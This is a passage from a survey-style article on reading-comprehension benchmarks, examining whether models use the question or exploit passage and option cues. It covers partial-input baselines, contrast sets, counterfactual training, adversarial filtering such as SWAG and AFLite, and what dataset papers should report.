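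Some newer models depend on overlap much less. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of item in texts of up to a million characters. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered all the easier questions correctly at every length. On the harder ones, GPT-5 scored between 87.5% and 100%, and Gemini 3 Flash between 56% and 94%. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, fell from 62.5% in the shortest texts to 25% in the longest. Each score is based on only 16 cases, so one answer changes it by about six points.

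A model that can answer without word overlap may still be misled by it. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that reasoning models became less accurate, and wrote longer reasoning, as irrelevant material in the input became more similar to the question. That material was similar in meaning as well as wording, so shared words may not have been the cause. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, separated the two by comparing a sentence with a paraphrase and with a sentence that used many of the same words but meant something else. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, the internal representation of the original was often closer to that of the sentence with shared words than to that of the paraphrase. The effect was weaker in later layers but never disappeared. They measured representations rather than answers to reading questions, so how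 much this affects benchmark scores is unclear.

Overlap can also make a new benchmark easy for a strong model. Banerjee and colleagues built a second test by hiding two related facts among thousands of unrelated ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 93% and 100% on it in texts of up to 700,000 characters. On the harder questions without shared words, it scored between 38% and 69% in texts of 200,000 to 700,000 characters. The two tests differ in other ways, but they attribute the high scores to the wording of the unrelated facts, which made the relevant ones easy to pick out. A model given one of these texts without the question would have almost no chance of guessing the answer, so a passage-only baseline would not reveal the problem.

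## Whether a full-input model ignores the question

A high passage-only score shows that a model can answer many of the items without the question. A full-input model may still use the question on those items, because it is a different model and was trained with the questions.

Suppose a full-input model scores 90% on the thousand invented cloze items, where always picking the first name scores 60%. It must be using the question on some items. But on the 600 items where the first name is correct, we can't tell from a correct answer whether the model used the question or just picked the first name.

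The full-input score can sometimes show that a model used the question for some items. A fixed rule that ignores the question could hardly exceed 20% exact match on SQuAD, so QANet must have used the question for most of the 70.7% it got right. On multiple-choice benchmarks, such a rule could normally score up to 100%, so the score alone can't show whether a model used the question. Researchers then have to change the item and see how the model responds.

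### Editing the context in language inference

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) test whether natural language inference models given the full input ignore the context. They compare a model to a person learning a task from examples that contain giveaway cues. A person who never sees the premise can learn only the cues, but one who sees the whole item may still learn the task properly.

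They used SNLI and δ-SNLI, an extension in which a third sentence makes the hypothesis more or less likely. For example, if the premise puts a man in a restaurant and the hypothesis is that he is eating, the news that he is browsing a menu weakens the hypothesis. The partial-input model saw only the hypothesis in SNLI and only the third sentence in δ-SNLI. It scored 70% and 65%, compared with 91% and 82% for the full-input model. Both were versions of RoBERTa-base. The main experiment had four steps:

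1. Select test items that the partial-input model or a bag-of-words model had labelled correctly. The bag-of-words model received the full input but used only its words and short phrases. These items were the likeliest to contain cues.
2. Edit the context so that the correct label changes, and leave the sentence with the suspected cue alone. In SNLI the context is the premise, and in δ-SNLI they edited the hypothesis.
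3. Have a second person label the edited item without seeing the old or new label.
4. Test the full-input model on the 600 edited items without retraining it.

In one SNLI example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise, in which she walks an ox through a green field, contradicts it. In the edited premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the correct label changes to entailment. A model that uses only the hypothesis must give the same label both times, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

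| Dataset | Original label | New label | Items | Full-input accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Entailment | Neutral | 50 | 76% |
| SNLI | Entailment | Contradiction | 50 | 76% |
| SNLI | Neutral | Entailment | 50 | 42% |
| SNLI | Neutral | Contradiction | 50 | 78% |
| SNLI | Contradiction | Entailment | 50 | 90% |
| SNLI | Contradiction | Neutral | 50 | 78% |
| δ-SNLI | Weakener | Strengthener | 150 | 76% |
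| δ-SNLI | Strengthener | Weakener | 150 | 75% |

Srikanth and Rudinger describe accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was 42% on neutral items turned into entailments. RoBERTa correctly labelled 90% of the contradictions turned into entailments, so it could recognise an entailment that an edit had created. Something in hypotheses written as neutral may have kept the model from changing its label, or the edited premises in this group may have supported entailment less clearly.

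The bag-of-words model scored only 16% on the edited SNLI items and 24.3% on the edited δ-SNLI items, so the words added in editing didn't reveal the new labels. But the model's score was bound to be low, because the items were chosen partly because it got their original versions right.

Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs". A high score means a full-input model might be ignoring the context, but doesn't prove that it is. Their results support this for one model on two datasets of short sentences, with no reading passages or questions. They don't show that a model trained on RACE uses the questions. The cues may also still have influenced the model they tested, since its accuracy averaged 73% on the edited SNLI items, well below the 91% on the ordinary test set, though the edited items may also be harder.

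### Training a model to fail without the question

Shah and colleagues expect a good reading-comprehension model to do poorly when its input is plainly insufficient, so they count it as a failure that their RoBERTa model scored 62.8% on RACE without the question. But choosing the only option that the passage supports is a sensible response to a missing question, and it is weak evidence of what the model does when the question is there.

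Their retraining changed two things. The model learned to judge each option separately as right or wrong, and it also trained on altered items, labelled wrong, in which the passage, question or option was blank or came from elsewhere. Another experiment with only the first change shows which mattered.

| Training | Complete items | Question blank | Passage blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8 | 62.8 | 49.1 |
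| Options judged separately | 83.9 | 60.0 | 49.4 |
| Options judged separately, with altered items | 83.9 | 12.4 | 20.6 |

The altered items caused almost all of the drop to 12.4%. To score this far below chance over thousands of items, the model must still detect something that distinguishes the correct option and rank that option lower because of it.

The procedure printed in the appendix may explain this result. The main text describes blanking the question for all of an item's options, but the printed procedure blanks it only for about one in 30 correct options, which it then labels wrong. If training followed that procedure, the model saw blank questions only with options that would otherwise have been correct, so it could have learned that a well-supported option with a blank question is wrong. The procedure blanks the passage for both correct and incorrect options, and the score without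 the passage stayed closer to chance, at 20.6%. The effect was weaker on a collection of school science questions, where accuracy without the question fell from 55.3% to 35.4%.

Shah and colleagues think the new training makes the model attend to all its inputs. The score on complete items barely changed, which is consistent with this view but also with a model that checks whether the question is blank and otherwise works as before. But some of the altered items had a real question from another item, and rejecting those takes more than checking for a blank. A better test would pair each passage and its options with a different question about the same passage.

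In one test with nothing left blank, a wrong option was replaced with a copy of the question, and that option's passage with ten more copies. Accuracy on RACE was 45.8% with ordinary training and 72.4% after the full retraining. However, it was 75.1% when the model only learned to judge options separately, so the altered items can't explain the improvement.

### Muting inputs to estimate their effects

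Yu and colleagues use a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to describe the problem. The passage, question and options each have one arrow to a "reasoning" node, which combines them and leads to the answer, and another arrow directly to the answer. The direct arrows represent shortcuts. *Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering* (2021) uses a similar graph for span benchmarks, where the direct arrow from passage to answer represents a preference for certain positions in the text.

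*Counterfactual VQA* (2020) explains how to divide an input's effect between such paths. Let *Y*(*x*, *m*) be the model's score for an answer with input *x* and reasoning result *m*. An asterisk means that the input is blank, or that the reasoning had only a blank input. Then

total effect = *Y*(*x*, *m*) − *Y*(*x*\*, *m*\*)

direct effect = *Y*(*x*, *m*\*) − *Y*(*x*\*, *m*\*)

indirect effect = *Y*(*x*, *m*) − *Y*(*x*, *m*\*).

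The last two add up to the first. The direct effect is what the input contributes when it can't influence the reasoning.

An ordinary BERT model has no separate reasoning component to hold fixed, so Yu and colleagues trained BERT-base on complete items and then "muted" one or more inputs at test time by leaving them blank. They used the remaining accuracy as an indication of how strong the direct effects were.

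| Input at test time | MCTest | DREAM | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 68.9 | 61.5 | 64.7 |
| Passage and options | 52.5 | 57.1 | 51.0 |
| Question and options | 24.2 | 32.8 | 41.6 |
| Options only | 22.4 | 33.4 | 34.7 |
| Chance | 25.0 | 33.3 | 25.0 |

Adding the passage to the options raised accuracy by 30.1 points on MCTest, 23.7 on DREAM and 16.3 on RACE. Adding the question instead changed accuracy by 1.8, −0.6 and 6.9 points, respectively. Yu and colleagues call the question's direct effect negligible and leave it out of their method, but omitting it is harder to justify for RACE than for the other two.

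In the graph, anything the model does without the question counts as a shortcut, including checking the options against the passage, so these estimates don't isolate shortcuts. The arrows are also assumptions about how the model works, and muting alone can't confirm them.

A different experiment in the same paper gives better evidence. Yu and colleagues replaced wrong options with correct answers to other questions about the same passage. For the question about what Marsh did after she left the lighthouse, the new wrong options might be "thirty years" and "Tom Reed". The passage supports both, so a model can no longer find the correct option just by checking which one the passage supports.

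| Wrong options replaced | MCTest | DREAM | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9 | 61.5 | 64.7 |
| One | 63.9 | 47.5 | 56.0 |
| Two | 59.4 | 39.2 | 50.1 |

On MCTest and RACE, which have four options, two replacements leave three options that the passage supports. A model that only looked for support would be right about a third of the time. BERT did much better, so it probably used the question, although it might also have ruled out options that didn't fit with the others, such as "thirty years" in a list of activities. DREAM has three options, so two replacements leave no original wrong option, and BERT's 39.2% is only six points above chance. This suggests that BERT made little use of the question on DREAM. The altered items may be unusual, though, because DREAM has only about 1.6 questions per dialogue and many dialogues can't supply two extra answers.

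Yu and colleagues propose a training method, Counterfactual Variable Control, that adds a shortcut branch to the network. For multiple-choice items, this branch receives only the passage and options, while the main branch also receives the question. Training multiplies the two branches' probabilities for each option and rewards a high product for the correct one. The aim is for the main branch to learn what the shortcut branch can't supply.

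At test time, one version of the method uses the main branch alone. The other starts from the product of the two probabilities and subtracts the shortcut's contribution. If the main branch gives an option probability *p* and the shortcut branch gives it *s*, the option's score is

*ps* − *cs* = (*p* − *c*)*s*,

where a small additional network chooses *c* for each item. Suppose the shortcut branch gives "lit a lamp every evening" 0.6 and "worked as a teacher" 0.2, while the main branch gives them 0.3 and 0.5. The products are 0.18 and 0.10, so the lamp wins. With *c* = 0.4, the scores become −0.06 and 0.02, and the model correctly chooses the teacher.

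Using the main branch alone raised BERT-base's accuracy on four kinds of altered items by an average of 6.4 points on MCTest, 3.1 on DREAM and 1.4 on RACE. Accuracy on the ordinary test sets changed by 1.5 points or less. But on DREAM items with two replaced options, accuracy rose only from 39.2% to 40.7%, so the method helped little on the items that most clearly require the question.

### Changing the question and keeping the passage

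The most direct test is to ask two questions with different answers about the same passage. Here is a pair for the lighthouse passage, with the options "worked as a teacher", "took lessons at the village school", "lit a lamp every evening" and "opened a bakery":

- What did Marsh do **after** she left the lighthouse? (worked as a teacher)
- What did Marsh do **before** she left the lighthouse? (lit a lamp every evening)

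| Answer to "after" | Answer to "before" | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Lamp | The model followed the change |
| Teacher | Teacher | The change had no effect, and the first answer may not have depended on the question |
| Lamp | Teacher | The model noticed the change but got the order of events wrong |

When two questions about the same passage have different correct answers, a fixed rule that ignores the question gives the same answer to both. Its accuracy on such pairs can reach 50%, but it never gets both questions right. A model's consistency is the share of pairs or larger groups on which it gets every question right. Consistency clearly above zero proves that the model uses the question, provided the correct answers within each group differ. Low consistency is ambiguous, because the model may have used the question but misread the passage.

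The edit should be small. If the second question were "Who repaired the lamp?", a model could find "Tom Reed" by looking for the sentence that mentions repairs. Replacing "after" with "before" leaves the other words the same, so a model can't tell the two answers apart by matching words.

Ning, Wu and colleagues (2020) built the *TORQUE* benchmark around such edits. Crowd workers read two sentences from a news article, wrote a question about the order of events, and marked every event that answered it. They then changed the time relation to produce new questions with different answers. *TORQUE* gives the example "He ate his breakfast and went out." A model that picks the only event other than eating is right when asked what happened after he ate, but wrong when asked what happened before, because that question has no answer.

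In the same paper, an older model, BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0, answered "a landslide" when asked what happened before, while and after a woman was trapped by a landslide. This example covers only one passage, and the model had no training on questions about time. After training on the new benchmark, RoBERTa-large gave exactly the right set of events for 51.1% of the test questions. Its consistency, the share of question groups in which every answer had an F1 of at least 80%, was 34.5%. A person who answered 100 of the questions scored 84.5% and 82.5% on the same two measures. RoBERTa therefore used the question in at least a third of the groups, but its consistency was 16.6 points below its accuracy, compared with 2 points for the person.

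### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) extended this approach to ten existing datasets. A contrast set is a test item together with slightly edited versions of it, most of which have a different correct answer. Researchers familiar with each dataset wrote the edits without checking them against a model, usually spending one to three minutes per edit.

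For DROP, they changed "shortest" to "longest" or "later" to "earlier", added reasoning steps, and changed the order of events. They had noticed that questions about which event came first tend to follow the order of the paragraph, and that the most common answer to "How many" questions is 2. The table also includes ROPES, in which a reader applies a background passage to a situation, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages.

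| Benchmark | Model | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (F1) | MTMSN | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref (F1) | XLNet | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES (exact match) | RoBERTa | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ (accuracy) | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |

The edits made the items only slightly harder for people, whose scores fell from 95.2 to 88.4 on Quoref and from 76.0 to 73.0 on ROPES.

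Consistency has to be lower than accuracy in this table because it counts a set only when the model gets every item right. Each ROPES set contains one original and one edited item. If the model's errors on the two were unrelated, it would get both right 0.477 × 0.325 = 15.5% of the time, close to the actual 17.6%. The drop in accuracy from 47.7% on original items to 32.5% on edited ones is more informative.

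These scores also don't isolate the use of the question, because some of the edits change the passage. In the Quoref example that Gardner and colleagues print, the question still asks who is armed with spy gadgets, but the edited passage gives the gadgets to someone else. A model that ignored the question could still change its answer to match. Reporting scores for question edits and passage edits separately would solve this. Gardner and colleagues also warn that a contrast set can show that a model fails but not that it succeeds in general, since nobody can write every possible variant.

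### Question changes with recent language models

Changing the question suits prompted language models because both versions of the item are complete, whereas removing part of the input can give misleading results. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested OLMo 3 32B on inference items with the nouns removed. The model kept 70% of its above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 23% on the first part of ANLI, another inference dataset. Including examples without nouns in the prompt helped no more than including ordinary ones, so the model didn't adapt to the missing words as a fine-tuned model can.

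Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, ran newer models on DROP's contrast sets. OpenAI's o3-mini had an F1 of 84.3 on the original questions and a consistency of 53.5%, while Llama 3.3 70B had an F1 of 70.9 and a consistency of 35.5%. They also tested pairs that kept the passage the same but added a reasoning step to the question. People wrote one group of these pairs, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the other.

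| Model | F1, human-written questions | Consistency, human-written pairs | F1, machine-written questions | Consistency, machine-written pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.3 | 28 | 81.8 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 34 | 84.8 | 60 |
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 60 | 90.9 | 76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.5 | 28 | 74.6 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.9 | 22 | 75.8 | 44 |

All five models got both questions right in at least 22% of the pairs, so none of them simply ignored the question. Their failures are harder to interpret, because the extra step makes the second question more difficult. The samples also seem to be small, since every consistency score is a multiple of two, as it would be with 50 pairs. The models scored higher on machine-written pairs, which is a reason for caution about letting a language model write the edits. Gill and colleagues found that NLP researchers still often preferred the machine-written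 versions for following the guidelines.

Pairs of opposite questions can distinguish a model that ignores the question from one that misreads the passage. Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models*, used pairs about whether one event in a passage came before or after another. With a plain prompt, Llama 3 8B answered 65.4% of the questions correctly and made at least one mistake in 57.6% of the groups. They then had the model write and answer changed versions of each question before answering the original. Accuracy rose to 75.9%, and the share of groups with a mistake fell to 32.7%.

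If every group is a pair whose correct answers are one "yes" and one "no", we can work out from these figures which mistakes became less common. With the plain prompt, there were 69.2 wrong answers per 100 pairs, spread over 57.6 pairs, so both answers were wrong in 11.6 pairs and exactly one was wrong in 46. When exactly one answer was wrong, the model had given the same answer to the "before" and "after" questions. With the new prompt, this happened in only about 17 pairs, while the number with both answers wrong rose slightly, to 15.5. When both were wrong, the model responded to the change in the question but had the order of events backwards.

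## What benchmark builders can do with the result

Builders who find a high passage-only score before release can remove items, collect them differently or change the answer format. Retraining a model to depend on the question, as Shah and colleagues tried, doesn't help builders, because the test items stay just as easy to guess.

### Removing the items a baseline solves

The simplest filter is to delete the items that a passage-only model answers correctly or, as Gururangan and colleagues did with SNLI, report them as a separate group. Ideally, the model's predictions come from cross-validation, so that it never trains on an item it is tested on.

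On RACE, such a filter would remove about 61% of the test items, based on RoBERTa's score when given only the passage and options. If the model either identified the correct answer from that input or guessed at random, about 13 of those 61 percentage points came from lucky guesses on items that may have no cue.

Dropping an item only when more than one model answers it correctly reduces the number of items lost to lucky guesses. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) applied such a rule to QuALITY, a benchmark of four-option questions about long articles. They removed the article instead of the question, and dropped an item if at least two of three language models still answered it correctly. Guessing alone would have removed 15.6% of the items, but the filter removed 49.7%. A fourth model, not used in the filtering, scored 33% on the remaining items without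 the article, compared with 25% expected from guessing, so some clues probably survived. The same rule would have removed 64.4% of RACE, leaving too few questions per passage for their purposes, so they left RACE unfiltered.

A filter can also delete sound items. RoBERTa scored 68.8% on OneStopQA without the question, probably in large part by rejecting options that the passage doesn't support. Removing every item it answered correctly would discard more than two thirds of a carefully written benchmark. It would also tend to keep items with a wrong answer key, since a model that reads well is marked wrong on those. It is therefore worth examining the flagged items before deleting them. Balepur and colleagues suggest using models' written reasoning, together with established rules for writing multiple-choice questions, to decide what to fix.

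The filtering model's score always falls after filtering, so the drop doesn't prove that the filter removed artifacts. Brown and colleagues therefore compared filtering with random removal. On VSI-Bench, the benchmark of template-based questions about videos, they used hand-written rules to remove 54% of the items. A fine-tuned model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. The gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while removing the same number of items at random left it at 12.4. On MMMU, where their test had found few learnable patterns, filtering out 100 questions had no more effect than removing 100 at random.

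Filtering VSI-Bench also changed what it measures. The filtering rules removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, so Brown and colleagues released the filtered version as a separate benchmark.

### Adversarial filtering and the failure of SWAG

Adversarial filtering repeats the process, training a new filter after each round of changes. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, introduced the method to build 113,000 items from video captions. Each item gives a sentence and the start of the next one, and the model chooses among four endings. One is usually the real caption, and a language model wrote the others. The method has five steps:

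1. Generate 1,023 wrong endings for each item, and provisionally choose nine as distractors.
2. Divide the items at random, and train a filter on 80% of them to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In the other 20%, find distractors that the filter ranks below the real ending. Replace two per item with candidates that it finds more convincing.
4. Divide the items again and repeat until the filter's accuracy stops falling.
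5. Have crowd workers remove endings that are gibberish or too good to count as wrong.

The filter combined four small models that used features such as length and word choice, mostly from the second sentence, so it was close to a partial-input baseline. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. The whole dataset cost $23,000, or about 20 cents per item.

But a stronger model that was not part of the filter still scored 43.6% from the endings alone, compared with 25% by chance. The best model given the full input scored 59.2%, and people scored 88%. Zellers and colleagues warned that subtle artifacts probably remained. Two months later, *BERT* (2018) reported a score 27.1 points above their best model's.

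In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated why. BERT scored 86.7% with the full input and 74.8% with only the endings. It still scored 60.4% when they also shuffled the words in each ending. Feng and colleagues cite SWAG as a warning that filtering with partial-input models may leave a dataset "just difficult enough to fool the baselines".

A stronger filter alone would not have been enough. When Zellers and colleagues repeated the filtering with BERT, its accuracy on endings from SWAG's language model never fell below about 75%, because none of the candidates were similar enough to human writing. When GPT, a better language model, wrote the endings, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%. The researchers used GPT and BERT to build HellaSwag, on which BERT scored 47.3% and people 95.6%. Chandak and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen3-4B later scored 87% from the endings alone,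 so this filtering didn't protect the benchmark permanently either.

### AFLite

SWAG's method needs a large supply of spare wrong answers. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced AFLite, which deletes whole items instead and so also works on existing datasets. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe the procedure:

1. Fine-tune a model on a small part of the data, such as 10%, and set that part aside.
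2. Use the model to turn each remaining item into a vector, a list of numbers that represents it.
3. Divide the items at random many times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on one part and have it predict the answers in the other.
4. Give each item a predictability score, the share of these predictions that were correct.
5. Delete the items with the highest scores, provided they exceed a threshold.
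6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until few items exceed the threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

If an item was in the prediction part 50 times and 45 of the predictions were correct, it scores 0.9. The vectors stay the same, so each round requires only fast linear classifiers. *WinoGrande* used RoBERTa for the vectors, and so did Le Bras and colleagues when they filtered SNLI from 550,000 training items to 92,000. The table shows accuracy in percent. The middle column is for models trained on 92,000 randomly selected items.

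| | Original SNLI | Random selection | Filtered SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, full input | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |

The hypothesis-only score fell by 23.5 points but stayed well above the 33% chance level. People's accuracy also fell, by 10.3 points, so the filter had removed many items that people found easy. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may delete "genuinely easy examples". The likely reason is that the vectors come from RoBERTa, which processed the full input. A linear classifier may find an item predictable because of an artifact or because RoBERTa's vectors already capture the information needed to answer it.

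Tests on other data suggest that models learn shortcuts from at least some of the deleted items. A milder filter, which kept 182,000 training items, raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 88.4% to 94.1% on test items designed to mislead models that rely on word overlap. When trained on a random selection of the same size, RoBERTa scored 56.6%. On several other tests, filtering made little difference or slightly lowered the score.

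Builders who want to remove passage-only cues could compute AFLite's vectors from the passage and options without the question. The published applications to SNLI and to a reading benchmark used other inputs or had other aims. *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023), for instance, applied a one-round version to the training items of TORQUE, the benchmark about the order of events, and deleted those that scored above 0.8.

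### Rejecting questions while people write them

Builders can also run a model while workers write questions, and reject any question it answers correctly. DROP did this with BiDAF, and Quoref did it with BERT. Both models were given the question as well as the passage, so neither check targeted answers that are predictable from the passage alone.

On Quoref's test set, passage-only BERT still scored 21.25% exact match, mostly by predicting the most frequent entity in the passage. A crowdworker could write five questions about the main character, and the annotation system would accept them all if the BERT model used for screening answered each one with someone else.

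The protection also depends on what the rejecting model has learned. Dasigi and colleagues say that their SQuAD-trained BERT would score zero F1 on Quoref because they rejected every question it could answer. After training on Quoref, BERT reached 66.39. Some of that gain may come from real skill at tracking references, but the model could also have learned new patterns in the workers' questions. Similarly, BiDAF reached 27.49 F1 on DROP after training on it.

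*CODAH* (2019) is a set of common-sense items that people wrote to be difficult for models. BERT scored 67.5% with the full input and 52.2% with only the answer options, so the options still contained many clues.

To target passage-only cues, builders could train a passage-only model on the items collected so far and use it to predict an answer from each new passage before a worker writes a question. They could then limit how often workers choose the predicted answer. Banning it completely would create a new cue. For example, if the prediction were always the main character, a model could learn that the main character is never the answer.

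Collecting questions this way is fairly expensive. *DROP* reports a budget of $60,000, which covered 96,567 questions and the extra answers used to check them. That is about 62 cents per question, three times as much as SWAG.

### Writing questions and distractors that need each other

A simple remedy for span benchmarks is to require a different answer for every question about a passage. On Quoref's test set, this would have lowered the passage-only ceiling to 18.8%, less than passage-only BERT scored. The collection software can enforce the rule by rejecting any answer the worker has already used. However, workers may have to ask about minor details once they have used the obvious answers. The rule also doesn't stop a full-input model from using the question only to match words.

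The rule has no such effect in a multiple-choice benchmark, where the distractors should be true statements from the passage that don't answer the question, like some of OneStopQA's misplaced details. If *j* of the options, including the answer, are true of the passage, a perfect reader who can't see the question is right 1/*j* of the time, unless the options reveal the question. On a four-option item with three true distractors, that is the same as chance.

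True distractors are risky because they may also answer the question. Suppose the question is what Marsh did after she left the lighthouse, and the correct answer is "taught at the school". The distractor "lit the lamp every evening" is safe, but "moved to the village" is arguably a second correct answer.

Having a language model write the distractors doesn't solve this problem. MMLU-Pro added machine-written distractors to make an older test harder. *BenchMarker* estimates that the share of items with a distractor that is actually correct rose from 10% to 22%. In one such item, the answer to how much an atomic number changes is "zero", and a new distractor is "does not change".

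### Pooling the options of several questions

Eltahir and colleagues propose a way to get more plausible distractors without writing new ones. They take several questions about the same passage, combine all the options into one shuffled list, and ask the model to match each question with an option, using each option only once. Five questions with four options each make a list of 20, which lowers the probability of guessing all five correctly from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1.86 million.

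All eleven language models tested on text did worse with pooled options. The table gives three of these models' scores as the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Model | QuALITY, separate | QuALITY, pooled | RACE, separate | RACE, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5 | 92.3 | 96.3 | 92.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.7 | 69.0 | 91.6 | 79.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4 | 46.7 | 89.5 | 63.7 |

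Eltahir and colleagues interpret the loss as credit a model had received for eliminating weak options. They also tested whether the longer list itself caused the loss. When they replaced all the wrong options with correct answers to questions about other articles, five models averaged 84.2% on QuALITY, compared with 59.6% with ordinary pooling and 75.8% with separate options. The models could therefore handle a long list if its wrong options were easy to reject.

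Removing the passage gave a less favourable result. Models lost a smaller share of their accuracy with pooled options than with separate ones, 49% against 56% on the filtered QuALITY items and 37% against 43% on RACE. The RACE figures imply that models still matched roughly 48% of the questions correctly with pooled options and no passage, whereas random guessing would score about 6%. Pooling removes much of the benefit of guessing, but it doesn't stop a model from matching questions to answers using general knowledge or wording.

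It should work much better against a model that has the passage but none of the questions. Even if such a model could pick out the four correct answers in a RACE group, it could only match them to the questions by chance. It would get one of the four right on average, or 25%, compared with RoBERTa's 60.8% on separate items. Eltahir and colleagues did not run this test, since they removed the passage but never the questions.

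Pooling requires several questions per passage, and RACE provided only 95 groups of four. An option for one question may also answer another question in the group. Three language models checked QuALITY for such options, and at least two flagged the same option for 7.5% of the questions, spread over 83 of the 300 groups. Excluding those groups raised the share that Gemini 3.6 Flash got entirely right from 52.0% to 56.2%.

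### What a dataset paper should report

A builder may reasonably leave a benchmark unchanged, but readers then need enough information to interpret its scores. The table lists what a paper should report and gives the values for DROP's test set. Paired scores are exact match and F1.

| What to report | DROP |
|---|---|
| Full-input score | 25.50 / 28.36 (QANet) |
| Passage-only score, same type of model | 0.14 / 2.26 |
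| Question-only score, same type of model | 4.18 / 8.59 |
| How the input was withheld | Zeros in place of the paragraph or question vectors |
| Answers the baseline can give | Spans only; training left out the 45% of questions without a span answer in the passage |
| Passage-only score of a model that can give every type of answer | Missing |
| Chance level | Missing; predicting common answers scores 0.07 / 1.44 |
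| Passage-only ceiling | Missing; 588 passages / 9,622 questions = 6.1% if no answers repeat |
| Uncertainty from sampling and random seeds | Missing |
| Human score with the full input | 94.09 / 96.42 |
| Human score without the question | Missing |
| Examples of what the passage-only model gets right and wrong | Missing from the main paper |
| Any model used to reject items | BiDAF, with passage and question |

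*DROP* reports more than many papers do, but some of its gaps, such as the missing ceiling and the lack of a baseline that can count, would have been easy to fill. *Quoref* reports passage-only scores for two models but no question-only score. Builders of multiple-choice benchmarks should also report the options-only score.

### Reporting in 2025 and 2026

*BenchMarker* surveyed 39 multiple-choice datasets and found that 23% of the papers reported no quality control. *MORABLES* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, warns that multiple-choice tests are vulnerable to annotation artifacts.

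Builders who withhold part of the input often withhold the source material. For *OKBench* (2025), a system that generates questions from recent news, human checkers answered each question first from memory and then again after reading the article. *DSGym* (2026) looked for data-analysis tasks that an agent could solve without the data files. One task was to decide whether a variable called "smoke" was numerical or categorical, and the agent correctly inferred from the name that it was categorical. *EpiQAL* also reports scores obtained without the document. These checks find items that don't need the source, but they keep the question. *BenchMarker* and the 2025 and 2026 studies by Balepur and colleagues remove the question, but from items that have no passage.

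Passage-only runs would be especially informative for reading benchmarks written by language models. *MultiWikiQA* (Smart, 2025) used a language model to write 1.2 million question-answer pairs about Wikipedia articles in 306 languages. Every answer appears word for word in its article, and a second step rephrased the questions to make simple word matching less effective. Rephrasing doesn't change which phrases the language model chose as answers, so a passage-only model could still learn any preference the language model had for certain kinds of phrases.
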